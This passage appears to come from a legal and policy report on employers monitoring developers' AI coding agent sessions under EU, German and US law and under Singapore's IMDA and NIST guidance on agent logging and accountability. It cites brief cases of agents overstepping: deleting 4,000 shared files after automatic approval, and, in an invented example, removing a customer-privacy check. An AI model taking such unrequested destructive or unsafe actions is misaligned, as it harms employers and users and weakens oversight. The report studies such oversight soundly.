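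Employers' organisations generally argue that the GDPR and the AI Act already regulate these systems, and that another law would add paperwork without much protection. This argument is partly persuasive for a company with one coding agent and one log. The company already has to check the same monitor against the GDPR, national labour law and possibly the AI Act, and a new law would add a fourth set of rules. Agents also change every few weeks, and a security team that had to repeat a consultation after each update would struggle to respond to a new attack.

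In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026), the labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano argue that privacy law protects the wrong thing. A company could collect little data, store it securely, tell everyone about it and still use it to set unreasonable targets. With coding agents, for example, an employer might lawfully count each developer's completed tasks and raise the quota every month. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to assess the risks to health, equality and autonomy before introducing a system, and to suspend it if it does harm. They would also ban intrusive surveillance and the monitoring of union activity, guarantee independent human review, and keep employers responsible for software they buy.

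They also cite an EU survey from October 2026, in which 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies said they used AI or algorithmic management. Performance monitoring was among the current uses that 36% named. The survey did not single out coding agents, but it suggests that an employer who used session data to assess people would have plenty of precedents.

Germany has had a similar argument about its own rules. In *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), the trade union federation DGB called for clear new codetermination rules. In December 2026 the DGB and the employers' federation, the BDA, agreed on a joint position about AI's economic opportunities but not on codetermination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026). Klengel (2026), in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, argues from the union side that works councils do their best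 to limit the risks of AI but also need standards that apply across companies. This argument is persuasive for monitors that a few large vendors sell to many employers, because a single council can negotiate how its employer configures Smart Reports but has little chance of getting Anthropic to add a minimum team size.

### Whether consultation helps

Some experimental evidence suggests that employers lose little by consulting workers. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consultation preserved productivity gains and improved job quality. The sample is very small, and firms that join such an experiment may already be on good terms with their staff. The result also concerns productivity and job quality, not whether a security monitor works better after consultation.

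The union IG Metall is also an employer, with about 2,500 employees. *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern*, a case study in the German magazine Neue Narrative, describes how the union's staff first tried out AI together in a protected setting. The results became the basis for binding agreements meant to encourage more use of AI in general but rule it out in some cases. Other employers may find it harder to make participation succeed, because a union has unusually strong reasons to do so.

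Employers also have a practical reason to consult developers about monitoring coding agents. The tests by Yang and colleagues suggest that a monitor would probably make fewer errors of both kinds if developers helped to write its rules. A works council that negotiated only about privacy could miss this benefit.

Aloisi and De Stefano warn that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before the employer installs it. But early negotiation takes time, and until it ends developers may have to use agents without the monitor or do without agents. A works agreement could shorten later delays by approving the monitor's purpose, the data it may collect and who may read that data. The security team could then change its blocking rules immediately, but would have to return to the council before it recorded prompts or gave managers access. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz und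 Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide from the German digital industry's association, covers how to draft such agreements on AI, which suggests that at least some technology employers regard these negotiations as a normal part of introducing AI.

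## United States law: employer consent rules and California's 2026 acts

An American employer can usually start monitoring its developers' coding agents without consulting the developers. Federal law forbids secret interception and unauthorised access, but an employer that pays for the accounts and has warned its staff rarely breaks either rule. Most of the remaining limits come from a few states' notice laws, from federal labour law, which protects workers who discuss their pay, and from four acts on AI at work that California passed in 2026.

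### Interception and unauthorised access

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) of 1986 treats messages in transit differently from stored ones. Its wiretap provisions make it a crime to capture other people's communications with a device unless a court has approved it or one of the parties has consented beforehand. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*, an overview of the act, lists penalties of up to five years in prison and fines of up to $500,000 for organisations. Victims can also sue. A second part of the act, the Stored Communications Act, forbids obtaining messages from a communication service's storage without authorisation.

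The U.S. Code (2024) defines "intercept" as using a device to acquire the contents of a communication. Claude Code's default telemetry omits the text of prompts, so collecting that telemetry is probably not interception. A gateway that reads prompts on their way to the model very likely intercepts them, in which case the employer needs an exception.

Consent is the safest exception for employers to rely on under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA). Courts often infer it from a clear warning, so an employee who knows that the company reads its network traffic and keeps using the network has usually consented. But a federal appeals court limited implied consent in *Watkins v. L.M. Berry & Co.* (1983), decided under the older wiretap law that the ECPA amended. The company had told its sales staff that it monitored their sales calls and would listen to a personal call only long enough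 to determine what kind of call it was. A supervisor then listened as Carmie Watkins told a friend about a job interview with another company. The court held that Watkins had consented only to the announced policy, and that knowing her employer was able to listen did not amount to consent.

By the same reasoning, a developer who has accepted a scan for leaked passwords has not necessarily agreed to let a supervisor read the question about a medical appointment. A scanner has to process the question before anyone can know it is personal, which resembles the brief listening Watkins's employer had announced, but storing the question and showing it to a manager goes further. An employer can largely avoid the problem by announcing that it keeps whole prompts, including personal ones.

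The ordinary-course-of-business exception fits less well. It exempts a "telephone or telegraph instrument, equipment or facility" that a business uses in its ordinary course, which suits a supervisor listening on an extension. It is doubtful that a software gateway counts as telephone equipment, so an employer would be unwise to rely on this exception alone.

The service-provider exception is more promising. Under the U.S. Code (2021), employees of a communication service may intercept messages when this is a "necessary incident" to running the service or protecting the provider's rights or property. An employer that runs its own gateway can argue that it provides such a service. If that argument holds, the exception fits well when the employer is looking for a production password, but not when it reads prompts to find out who works slowly.

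An employer that configures the agent to send its requests openly to the gateway can argue that it is the intended recipient and therefore a party to the communication. It cannot argue this if the gateway secretly decrypts traffic addressed to the AI provider.

Reading stored transcripts carries less legal risk for the employer. The Stored Communications Act exempts access that the service's own provider has authorised. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), an appeals court applied this exemption to an insurance company that had searched an insurance agent's email on its own server. With the Compliance API, Anthropic runs the server and authorises its customer's access, so the exemption should cover an employer that reads its developers' transcripts.

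An employer that used saved login details to open a developer's personal Claude account would risk breaking the law, even on a laptop it owned. In 2008 a federal court in New York found that a fitness company, Pure Power Boot Camp, had broken the law by opening a former employee's private Hotmail account with login details saved on a company computer.

Some states are stricter about consent. California forbids recording a confidential communication unless all parties agree, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026). An employer there needs the developer's consent as well as the AI provider's.

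None of these rules resembles the European proportionality test. Once a developer has consented, the ECPA does not limit how many transcripts the employer stores, how long it keeps them or whether a manager uses them in a performance review.

### What the state notice laws require

New York, Connecticut and Delaware each require private employers to tell employees about electronic monitoring:

| State | What the notice must say | When and how | Penalty |
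|---|---|---|---|
| New York (since 2022) | That the employer may monitor phone, email and internet use at any time and by any lawful means | In writing on hiring, with the employee's acknowledgement, and on display at work | Up to $500 for the first offence, $1,000 for the second and $3,000 for each later one |
| Connecticut (since 1998) | Which types of monitoring may occur | In writing beforehand; a notice on display is enough | The same amounts as New York |
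| Delaware (since 2001) | The employer's monitoring policies or activities | Each day the employee uses the company's email or internet access, or once with the employee's acknowledgement | $100 per violation |

The penalties are too small to influence a large company. The laws also have gaps that affect agent monitoring. New York and Delaware exempt processes that manage the type or volume of traffic, do not target a particular person, and serve only to maintain or protect the computer system. A DLP scanner that blocks passwords for everyone may therefore need no notice, but an archive of transcripts filed under developers' names would have trouble qualifying for the exemption. Connecticut's law covers information collected on the employer's premises, so it is unclear whether it covers a developer working from home. It also lets employers monitor without notice if they have reasonable grounds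 to suspect certain kinds of misconduct.

A developer learns very little about agent sessions from a general notice. New York prescribes the substance of the notice, and an employer can comply by copying the statute's wording. Suppose a developer signed such a notice when joining an online shop in 2023, and the shop turned on session transcripts in September 2026. The law does not clearly require a second notice, because the first already covered internet use "at any and all times". Yet the developer would not know that the shop now stored prompts word for word, who could read them, or when they would be deleted. Connecticut requires employers to name the types of monitoring, so developers there have a better argument that the employer should have mentioned transcripts.

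An employer has its own reason to be specific, because the *Watkins* court looked closely at what the company had announced. The notice could be short: "We store the full text of your agent sessions for 90 days. The security team may open them after an alert. Managers may not." A developer would learn more from this than from the wording New York prescribes, and it would be harder for anyone to claim later that they had not consented.

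### The question about colleagues' pay

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Employers may not forbid them to discuss their wages or punish them for doing so. The act excludes supervisors, so it may not cover some team leads.

The developer's question during the payment-test session about colleagues' pay was probably not protected activity by itself, because the act protects "concerted" activity and no colleague was involved. That would change if the developer were preparing to raise pay with others, for example by asking the agent to draft a message to the team about it.

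An employer that punished the developer for the question could still break the law. In 2011 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled against the research company Parexel for dismissing an employee to prevent her from discussing pay with her colleagues. The board held that the dismissal was unlawful even though she had not yet acted with anyone. A manager who read the pay question in a transcript and dismissed the developer as a likely troublemaker would be in much the same position as Parexel.

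The developer would have to show why the manager acted, which is usually the hard part. Stored sessions could help, because Anthropic's log of calls to the Compliance API might show that somebody fetched the transcripts two days before the dismissal. The developer would probably have to go through the board or a court to get that log.

The board also restricts surveillance itself. Employers may generally observe what workers do openly on company premises, but they may not spy on organising, go out of their way to watch it, or give workers the impression that they are doing so. A scanner that was already searching every prompt for passwords before any organising began is probably lawful. A company that started searching transcripts for "union" or "salary" after hearing about a meeting would risk a complaint.

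In October 2022 the board's general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, proposed a stricter test in a memo. The board would presume a violation if an employer's monitoring and management practices, taken as a whole, would tend to discourage a reasonable employee from protected activity. The employer could rebut this by showing that the practices were narrowly tailored to a legitimate need, but it would still normally have to disclose what technology it used, why, and what it did with the information. A log of agents' commands would probably have passed this test. A six-year archive of every prompt would have been harder to defend, because a developer who knows about it has good reason not to draft a message about pay on a work laptop.

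Her acting successor, William Cowen, withdrew the memo in February 2025. The board had never adopted the test, so its existing rulings on surveillance and pay discussions remained in place. The withdrawal still mattered because the general counsel decides which complaints go before the board.

Developers with a union have more influence over monitoring. In 1997 the National Labor Relations Board held that Colgate-Palmolive had to bargain with its union over hidden cameras, and a union could argue that the same applies to new monitoring that may lead to discipline. But only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, so most developers don't have this option.

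### California's four acts

Governor Gavin Newsom signed all four California acts on 30 September 2026. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, notes that most bills signed in 2026 take effect on 1 January 2027. SB 947 sets a later date.

| Act | What it covers | Does it reach agent monitoring? | Main exemptions | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal based on automated systems | Yes, if the employer disciplines someone on the strength of an automated report or score | Some union contracts; some federal aerospace and defence work | 1 July 2027 |
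| AB 1883 | AI that infers employees' emotions or collects neural data | Only if the monitor assesses how developers feel | Safety, in unclear terms; the same federal work | 1 January 2027 |
| AB 1331 | Surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Hardly ever | Court orders; some badges and alarms; the same federal work | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 951 | Notices of mass layoffs caused by AI | No | Workplaces with fewer than 75 people; disasters and war | 1 January 2027 |

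### Automated discipline under SB 947

SB 947 is the most relevant of the four to developers. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) defines an automated decision system as a process derived from AI, machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics. To qualify, the process must produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, that assists or replaces human judgement and materially affects people. The definition excludes firewalls, antivirus software, databases, and tools that manage logins and permissions. It does not mention DLP software or coding agents.

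The act leaves employers free to monitor as much as they like and restricts what they do with the result:

| How the employer uses the monitor | Does SB 947 apply? |
|---|---|
| A scanner blocks a dummy card number | No, since the block is not a decision about the developer |
| An AI triage agent reports a developer, and the company dismisses the developer mainly because of the report | Yes |
| A manager reads a transcript and issues a warning | No, unless an automated output mainly led to the warning |
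| A manager ranks developers by commits and dismisses the last | Unclear, because a plain table of figures may count as a database |
| An AI rating of someone's prompts lowers their bonus | Probably not, unless the cut is a form of discipline |

An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the output, and the employer may not use the output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it misleading.

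This protection is weaker than it sounds, because the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a triage agent reports that a developer ordered the deletion of 4,000 shared files. The reviewer opens the transcript, mistakes a line from a colleague's project instruction file for the developer's request, and confirms the agent's mistake while complying with the law. An earlier version of the bill would have required an independent investigation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). That might have led the reviewer to check the telemetry or ask the developer.

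The employer must also give the employee written notice, but only when it announces the decision. The notice must state that the employer primarily relied on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output, and it must name a contact. The act does not require a hearing beforehand. On request, the employer must describe the employee's own data that the system used. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that legislators replaced a right to a copy of 12 months of data with the right to a description. A description of a prompt is much weaker evidence than the prompt itself for a developer trying to prove what they asked an agent to do.

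One change in wording could affect union organising. According to the committee, the June version barred systems that predict "or" take adverse action against a worker for exercising legal rights. The final text uses "and" instead. Under a literal reading, an employer could use session data to predict who might start a union, provided the system did not also act against them. Other laws, including federal labour law, could still apply.

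The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the act, with a penalty of $500 per violation. Legislators removed employees' right to sue under it directly, but employees may still be able to seek penalties on the state's behalf under California's Private Attorneys General Act. No court has yet decided whether they can. If someone shows that the employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

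A union contract can waive the act if it does so explicitly and provides other protection from algorithmic management. The act also exempts uses that federal law or a federal contract reasonably requires for developing aircraft, or products for national security, military, space or defence purposes. The exemption covers only those operations, so a defence contractor could not apply it to the team that maintains its canteen website.

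### Emotions, bathrooms and layoffs

AB 1883 forbids employers to use AI-based surveillance tools to infer employees' emotional states or to collect neural data (measurements of the nervous system). ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the ban on inferring emotions as covering predictions from biometric data, but the text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) does not limit it to such data. The bill defines a surveillance tool as almost any system that collects employees' data or communications, so an employer would probably break the law by using a program that reads developers' prompts and labels the writers "frustrated" or "disengaged". An employer whose coding agent remarks on a developer's bad mood is less likely to break it, because the employer is not using the agent to infer emotions.

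Insider-threat software is the most likely source of conflict. Some security teams look for resentful employees, fearing that they may steal data, and could treat an angry prompt as evidence of resentment. The act does not prohibit surveillance tools used "to ensure safety", but it is unclear whether this lets them infer emotions or only confirms that other safety tools remain legal. The April version was clearer because it allowed safety tools only if they did not infer emotions. An employer can avoid the question by looking for unusual downloads instead of signs of resentment.

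Earlier versions would also have banned tools that infer whether workers are engaging in protected activity, such as organising. Legislators removed that provision, which would have been the most relevant to the question about pay.

AB 1331 forbids surveillance in workplace bathrooms and lets employees leave surveillance devices outside. GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) gives the act's definition of a surveillance tool, which is broad enough to include a monitored laptop. But an employer does not break the law if an employee voluntarily takes the laptop into a bathroom, so the act will almost never affect an agent session.

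The original bill was much broader. CalMatters' *AB 1331* (2026) shows that the first version covered private, off-duty areas and required employers to disable surveillance tools during off-duty hours. A 2025 version covered bathrooms, locker rooms, changing areas, breakrooms, lactation spaces and cafeterias, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331*. The bill stalled that year, and SHRM, a human resources association that had lobbied against it, claimed some of the credit. Legislators revived the bill in 2026 but narrowed it to bathrooms.

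The off-duty rule could have caused problems with coding agents, which developers sometimes leave running overnight. An agent can still delete a database while its developer is off duty. A rule that ended all monitoring after working hours would have protected the developer's time off but left the agent unmonitored. A better rule for agents would distinguish the log of what the agent does from the record of when its developer is at the keyboard.

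SB 951 regulates layoff notices, not monitoring. California already requires 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, meaning at least 50 people within 30 days. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), an employer whose layoff results wholly or substantially from automation must also state in the notice how many jobs are affected, which functions it will automate and what type of AI it will use. If a company trained agents on its developers' transcripts and then dismissed the developers, it would have to identify the automated work, but not the source of the training data.

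### Employees' privacy rights in California

Californian employees also have rights under the state's Consumer Privacy Act, which has fully applied to them since an exemption for employers' records expired in January 2023. The act covers companies with annual revenue above roughly $26 million and some smaller ones that trade heavily in personal data.

Such an employer must tell employees, at or before collection, what categories of personal information it collects, why, and how long it keeps each category or how it decides that period. Collection must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. This requirement is closer to the European rule than anything in the ECPA is. An online shop that turned on agent transcripts would therefore have to do more in California than in New York, where a broad warning is enough.

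Employees can also request the specific information their employer holds about them. The employer has 45 days to answer and can extend this once. A developer accused of deleting the 4,000 files could use this right to request the session itself, which would partly make up for SB 947's weaker right to a description. Employees can request deletion too, but employers can refuse if they need the data for security, among other reasons. An employer could reasonably cite security to keep the log of an agent's commands, but it would have more trouble doing so to keep the question about the appointment.

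California's privacy agency finalised rules on automated decisions in September 2025, and employers that already use such systems must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision, such as one about pay, promotion or dismissal. Employers must notify employees before using the system, and in some cases employees can opt out or appeal to a human. The rules do not apply if a person who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

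SB 947 leaves the agency's rules in place, so some employers will have to comply with both. An employer whose managers always review an AI report properly may fall outside the agency's rules but still have to give employees the notice SB 947 requires. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), by CDF Labor Law, a firm that represents employers, describes the act as another layer of regulation.

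The agency also requires a risk assessment if an employer uses automated processing to infer employees' performance from systematic observation. A product that rated developers' prompting skill from their sessions would probably need one. Since October 2025, California's civil rights rules have also required employers to keep for four years the data from automated systems used in employment decisions. The rules are meant to preserve evidence of discrimination, but an employer that used transcripts to score its developers might have to keep those transcripts as well. An employer could avoid both requirements by not scoring its developers.

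### The unions' case and the employers' case

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored or co-sponsored all four acts, called them the strongest AI guardrails in the country. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, said they would ensure human control and limit surveillance. Three of the acts change little for someone whose employer reads agent sessions, though the four may be the country's strongest in some respects.

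The unions' main argument for SB 947 was that software already makes decisions about people's livelihoods. Their coalition cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, in which 60% of managers said they used AI for critical decisions about workers, and 20% of those (about 12% of all the managers) let it make final decisions without human input. ResumeBuilder is a company that sells help with job applications, so its figures are weak evidence of how common the practice is. The coalition also pointed to warehouses where algorithmic speed quotas led workers to skip bathroom breaks.

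On AB 1883, the federation argued that surveillance could prevent workers from organising, and cited a company that claimed it could calculate a "union vulnerability index". Agent sessions would make such predictions easier, because developers type complaints into them that they might never put in a staff survey. This is a reason to have a rule about protected activity, but the final act does not contain one.

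The employers' coalition, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the June version of SB 947 regulated even low-risk tools, would raise costs and would expose small firms to litigation. The final act partly meets this objection because it gives employees no direct right to sue and does not require an independent investigation. An employer that uses an agent monitor only to stop leaks will have to do almost nothing to comply.

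Employers had a better argument against the early version of AB 1883. They said that if employees discuss protected activity in company messages, "those communications are under cybersecurity programs" or stored on a server anyway. That is true wherever a company runs a data loss prevention (DLP) scanner. A privacy filter may also have to recognise a protected topic to hide it, as Anthropic's Smart Reports do with sessions about union activity, so a ban on any tool that infers protected activity could have made such filters illegal.

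However, this is a reason to write the rule differently rather than to have none. Legislators could have let security software process such messages while forbidding employers to search for them, report them to managers or build predictions from them. The scanner could then still block the password, but the employer could not use it to look for the developer who had asked about pay.

Employers and unions also disagreed about advance notice. AB 1221, which failed, would have required employers to give written notice 30 days before introducing a surveillance tool, with a description of the data and its purpose (GovBuddy, 2026). SB 7, the 2025 predecessor of SB 947, also required notice before use. Newsom vetoed it partly because it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", and SB 947 then left out this requirement. His objection is reasonable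 for a program that sorts customer reviews or schedules meetings. It is much less persuasive for a system that stores everything a developer types to an agent, because the employer could explain that in a few sentences.

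## Government guidance on AI agents and what it says about the people who use them

Governments have begun to advise employers on managing AI agents, but so far they have said much more about what to log than about what to tell the developers whose sessions are logged.

The most detailed guidance is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It is voluntary advice for organisations that deploy agents. The current version, updated on 5 June 2026, incorporates comments from more than 60 companies.

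American guidance is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how companies should identify agents, limit their access and record their actions. They work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, and their draft consists largely of questions and plans for a project. Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the draft, reports in the talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that it drew more than 600 formal responses. In mid-November NIST was still inviting comments on its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI). American employers therefore have no NIST requirements on agent logs yet.

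### What to record and who reads it

IMDA treats logging as a core component of an agent, along with its model and tools. It recommends monitoring what passes between the user and the agent, how the agent uses its tools, and how the model reasons. For the failing payment test, that would cover the developer's prompts, the agent's use of its tools to open the settings file, and its reason for opening it. This monitoring would in one respect go further than the Compliance API, because Anthropic's transcripts leave out the reasoning.

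IMDA advises employers to decide what the monitoring is for and then prioritize high-risk activities, such as payments and database changes. It doesn't ask every employer to keep everything. An employer that followed this advice would have good reason to log access to production passwords but almost no reason to keep a developer's question about a medical appointment.

IMDA wants people to review alerts in proportion to the risk. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones may require stopping the agent until someone reviews them. In IMDA's example division of work, the product team that introduces the agent monitors it after deployment, and the security team sets basic safeguards and tests for weaknesses. In a small company, the product team may well include the developer's manager, and IMDA does not advise against that.

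Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log "their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". They also propose tracking where prompts and other inputs came from. This would help with Anthropic's transcripts, in which a colleague's project instructions can look like the developer's own message. Booth and colleagues do not discuss who should read the logs.

### A separate identity for the agent

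Claude Code's logs normally record the agent's commands under the developer's name, and both governments' advice suggests changing this. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and recording whether the agent is acting independently or on someone's behalf. Booth and colleagues likewise want access systems to distinguish agents from people while linking each agent to a specific user.

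For the 4,000 deleted files, the log could then show that an agent acting for the developer deleted them after an automatic reviewer approved the command. This does little for privacy, because the log would still name the developer, but it would stop a reader from assuming that the developer had deleted the files by hand.

Booth and colleagues also ask how to achieve non-repudiation, meaning proof of who authorised an action that the person cannot later deny. Such proof could harm a developer who approved the deletion and protect one who didn't. But proof that someone clicked "approve" doesn't show that they understood the request. IMDA describes how Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complex commands in plain language before asking for approval. For a database backup, for example, it tells the engineer that the command will not change the original database. If that explanation were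 wrong and the log contained only the command and the approval, the engineer would appear to be at fault. The log should therefore include whatever the engineer read before approving.

Two industry coalitions asked NIST for a clear distinction between "human intent and agent execution", so that organisations can reconstruct a failure and assign responsibility for it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. For developers, this distinction is probably the most valuable feature a log could have.

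### Measuring the people who approve

IMDA also recommends monitoring the people who supervise agents. The current version of its guidance added measures of how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean someone approves everything, and a fast response may mean they have stopped reading. IMDA also suggests using data analytics to find "outlier" humans whose decisions differ greatly from the norm.

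The concern is legitimate because developers approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests, and employers that rely on human approval need to know whether it works. But these measures also record how each developer works, and IMDA does not warn employers against using them in performance reviews.

These measures could also be unfair. Suppose 2,000 equally careful developers each receive 100 requests and refuse 3% on average. By chance alone, about 95 would refuse none, and an analyst looking for outliers might suspect them all. Response times have a similar problem, because a developer can safely approve a familiar test command in a second. Developers who know someone is timing them can also wait before clicking.

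An employer could learn more by planting a few harmless imitations of dangerous commands, as Anthropic did in its study of permission requests, and reviewing the results by team. That would show whether approval requests are working, without ranking individual developers.

IMDA suggests that employers can require a written justification before someone approves or refuses a high-risk action. Writing one takes time, but it gives developers evidence of their reasoning from before anyone knew how the action would turn out.

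### What employers should tell developers

The NIST draft on agents asks for extensive records and pays little attention to workers, mentioning privacy only in a general disclaimer. Singapore's framework, published by IMDA, also asks for extensive records, but it gives a good deal of advice about employees who use agents and names coding assistants as an example. It says employers should train these employees, explain what the agent can do, and make sure they keep the skills to work without it. It also suggests letting users set their own approval limits within those of the organisation.

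Nearly all of this concerns the developer as the agent's operator. There is much less for the developer as the subject of a record:

| Protection | IMDA | Booth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Explain how agents collect, store and use users' data (section 2.4.2). Nothing specific about telling staff who reads the logs. | Nothing |
| Privacy | Follow the organisation's own privacy policy, and obtain explicit consent "where necessary" (2.4.2). | Nothing specific to employees |
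| Retention | No period. Records of problematic behaviour and failures should be impossible to delete (2.3.3). | No period |
| Appeal | A human contact for users if the agent malfunctions or they are dissatisfied with a decision (2.4.2). No appeal against being called an outlier. | Nothing |

An employer could read the advice on users' data generously, as covering the monitor's logs too, but could also comply with its wording by explaining what the agent does with prompts without mentioning that the security team reads them.

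One of the framework's examples has the same gap. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, gave its own developers two coding agents in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. It started with less critical systems and barred connections to outside tools while it built central logging. It also let developers use a sandbox so that agents would ask for approval less often. IMDA reports that GovTech considers it essential to balance risk and "developer experience", but IMDA's account doesn't mention what GovTech told its developers about the central logs.

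The choice of contributors may partly explain this. IMDA thanks dozens of companies and professional bodies and eight government agencies, but does not thank any trade union or Singapore's Ministry of Manpower. People who build and buy agents are likely to think of alert fatigue, because it makes their products work badly, but they have less reason to think of a developer who wants to see the records kept on them.

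### Who answers for the agent's actions

According to IMDA, organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for the agents' actions. This leaves open whether a developer should answer for every mistake their agent makes or only for their own carelessness.

A log showing that an automatic reviewer approved a deletion is a good defence for the developer only if the employer asks who made the bad decision. If the employer blames the developer whatever happened, the developer would do better with an agent that can't delete shared files at all.

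IMDA's list of responsibilities supports the narrower view. Users should use agents responsibly, attend training, follow the rules and report faults. Leaders decide what agents may do, product teams make them reliable, and security teams set the safeguards. A developer who has met all the users' duties could reasonably argue that the deleted folder was another team's failure. The consultancy PwC Singapore divides responsibility similarly for an agent that drafts reports. Its technical team is responsible for the design and safeguards, while the people who use a draft have to check it first.

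Contracts with AI providers put pressure on the employer. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Providers generally give users the rights to the generated code and make them responsible for checking that it is correct and lawful. Cursor and Replit also require users to indemnify them, that is, to cover their losses from certain legal claims.

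When a company buys the tool, the company is usually the "user" who accepts these terms. The terms then govern how the provider and the employer share a loss, not whether the employer may blame a developer. But an employer that can't recover its loss from the provider has one more reason to keep records and find out which employee was involved. If developers use personal accounts for work, the terms may bind them personally. Anthropic's consumer terms, which Treude examined, limit Anthropic's total liability to the greater of $100 and the amount the customer paid.

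OpenAI's terms give employers a more specific reason to keep records. OpenAI offers to indemnify business customers against some claims over its models' output, but not if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features. An employer that wants this protection should be able to prove that the features were on. A history of the managed configuration would show that without storing any prompts.

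It is harder to prove that nobody ignored a safety feature. If the log shows that a developer overrode a warning, the employer might lose its indemnity, so it has a reason to forbid overrides. Developers would then be unable to override false alarms. This probably matters more when someone claims that an agent copied their code than when an agent deletes a folder, since the indemnity concerns the model's output.

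Treude argues that these terms treat whatever an agent does as the user's own act, however little the user had to do with it. He suggests recording responsibility separately for each stage of the work. In an invented case, an agent at an online shop removes the check that stops customers from seeing one another's orders:

| Stage | What happened | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the task | A developer asked the agent to make the orders page faster | Transcript |
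| Approving the plan | The developer approved a plan that didn't mention the check | Transcript, and telemetry if it records approvals |
| Making the change | The agent removed the check | Transcript and command log |
| Merging the change | A colleague reviewed the code and accepted it | Code repository |

Companies normally keep their code history for years. Once they delete the transcript and the log, the repository may be the only record left. It names the developer as the author and the colleague as the reviewer but doesn't show what the developer asked for. Treude therefore wants tools to record the prompts, tool calls and model version behind each change. Developers have a strong interest in keeping such records for code that goes into use, but much less interest in having the rest of what they type recorded.

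### An auditor's request and a privacy officer's objection

Suppose the shop's auditor asks for a year of complete transcripts to check that agents have stayed within their limits, but the privacy officer wants to delete every transcript after 30 days because they contain developers' personal questions.

The auditor could cite IMDA's advice to audit agents regularly and maintain "complete audit trails", but IMDA explains that phrase as preserving failures and problematic behaviour, not every session. The privacy officer could reply that IMDA also tells organisations to handle users' data according to their own privacy policies, and that the shop's policy could set a 30-day retention period. IMDA's framework therefore supports keeping the session in which the agent deleted 4,000 files, but provides little support for keeping the thousands in which nothing went wrong.

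The NIST draft helps the auditor even less. Booth and colleagues are interested in tamper-proof logs and the origin of prompts, but a tamper-proof log can still expire after 30 days. OpenAI's terms support keeping the configuration history for a year or longer, since a legal claim may come late. Treude's proposal supports keeping the prompts that produced code the shop still uses, which may be the auditor's best argument for going beyond 30 days. If European law applies, the auditor would also have to explain why checking the agents requires every session.

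The auditor may not need a year of transcripts. Dayos, an automation company that IMDA describes, lets an agent handle simple IT requests by itself and has a reviewer check a selection of its decisions every two weeks. The shop's auditor could do the same before the transcripts expire. If the shop had 2,000 developers who each ran five sessions per working day, a random sample of 300 sessions every two weeks would cover about 7,800 sessions a year, or 0.3% of the total. If agents exceeded their limits in 1% of sessions, each sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. To protect privacy further, the auditor could start with the command logs and open a transcript only if a command looked wrong.

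Sampling would probably miss rare incidents. If only one session in 100,000 involved a theft, a sample of 300 would have about a 0.3% chance of including it, so the shop would still depend on alerts and on people reporting problems. It could lock each reported session against deletion, as IMDA advises for failures, and let the rest expire after 30 days, but it would lose the record of any incident that nobody had noticed by then. Neither IMDA nor Booth and colleagues suggest how long the shop should keep its transcripts.
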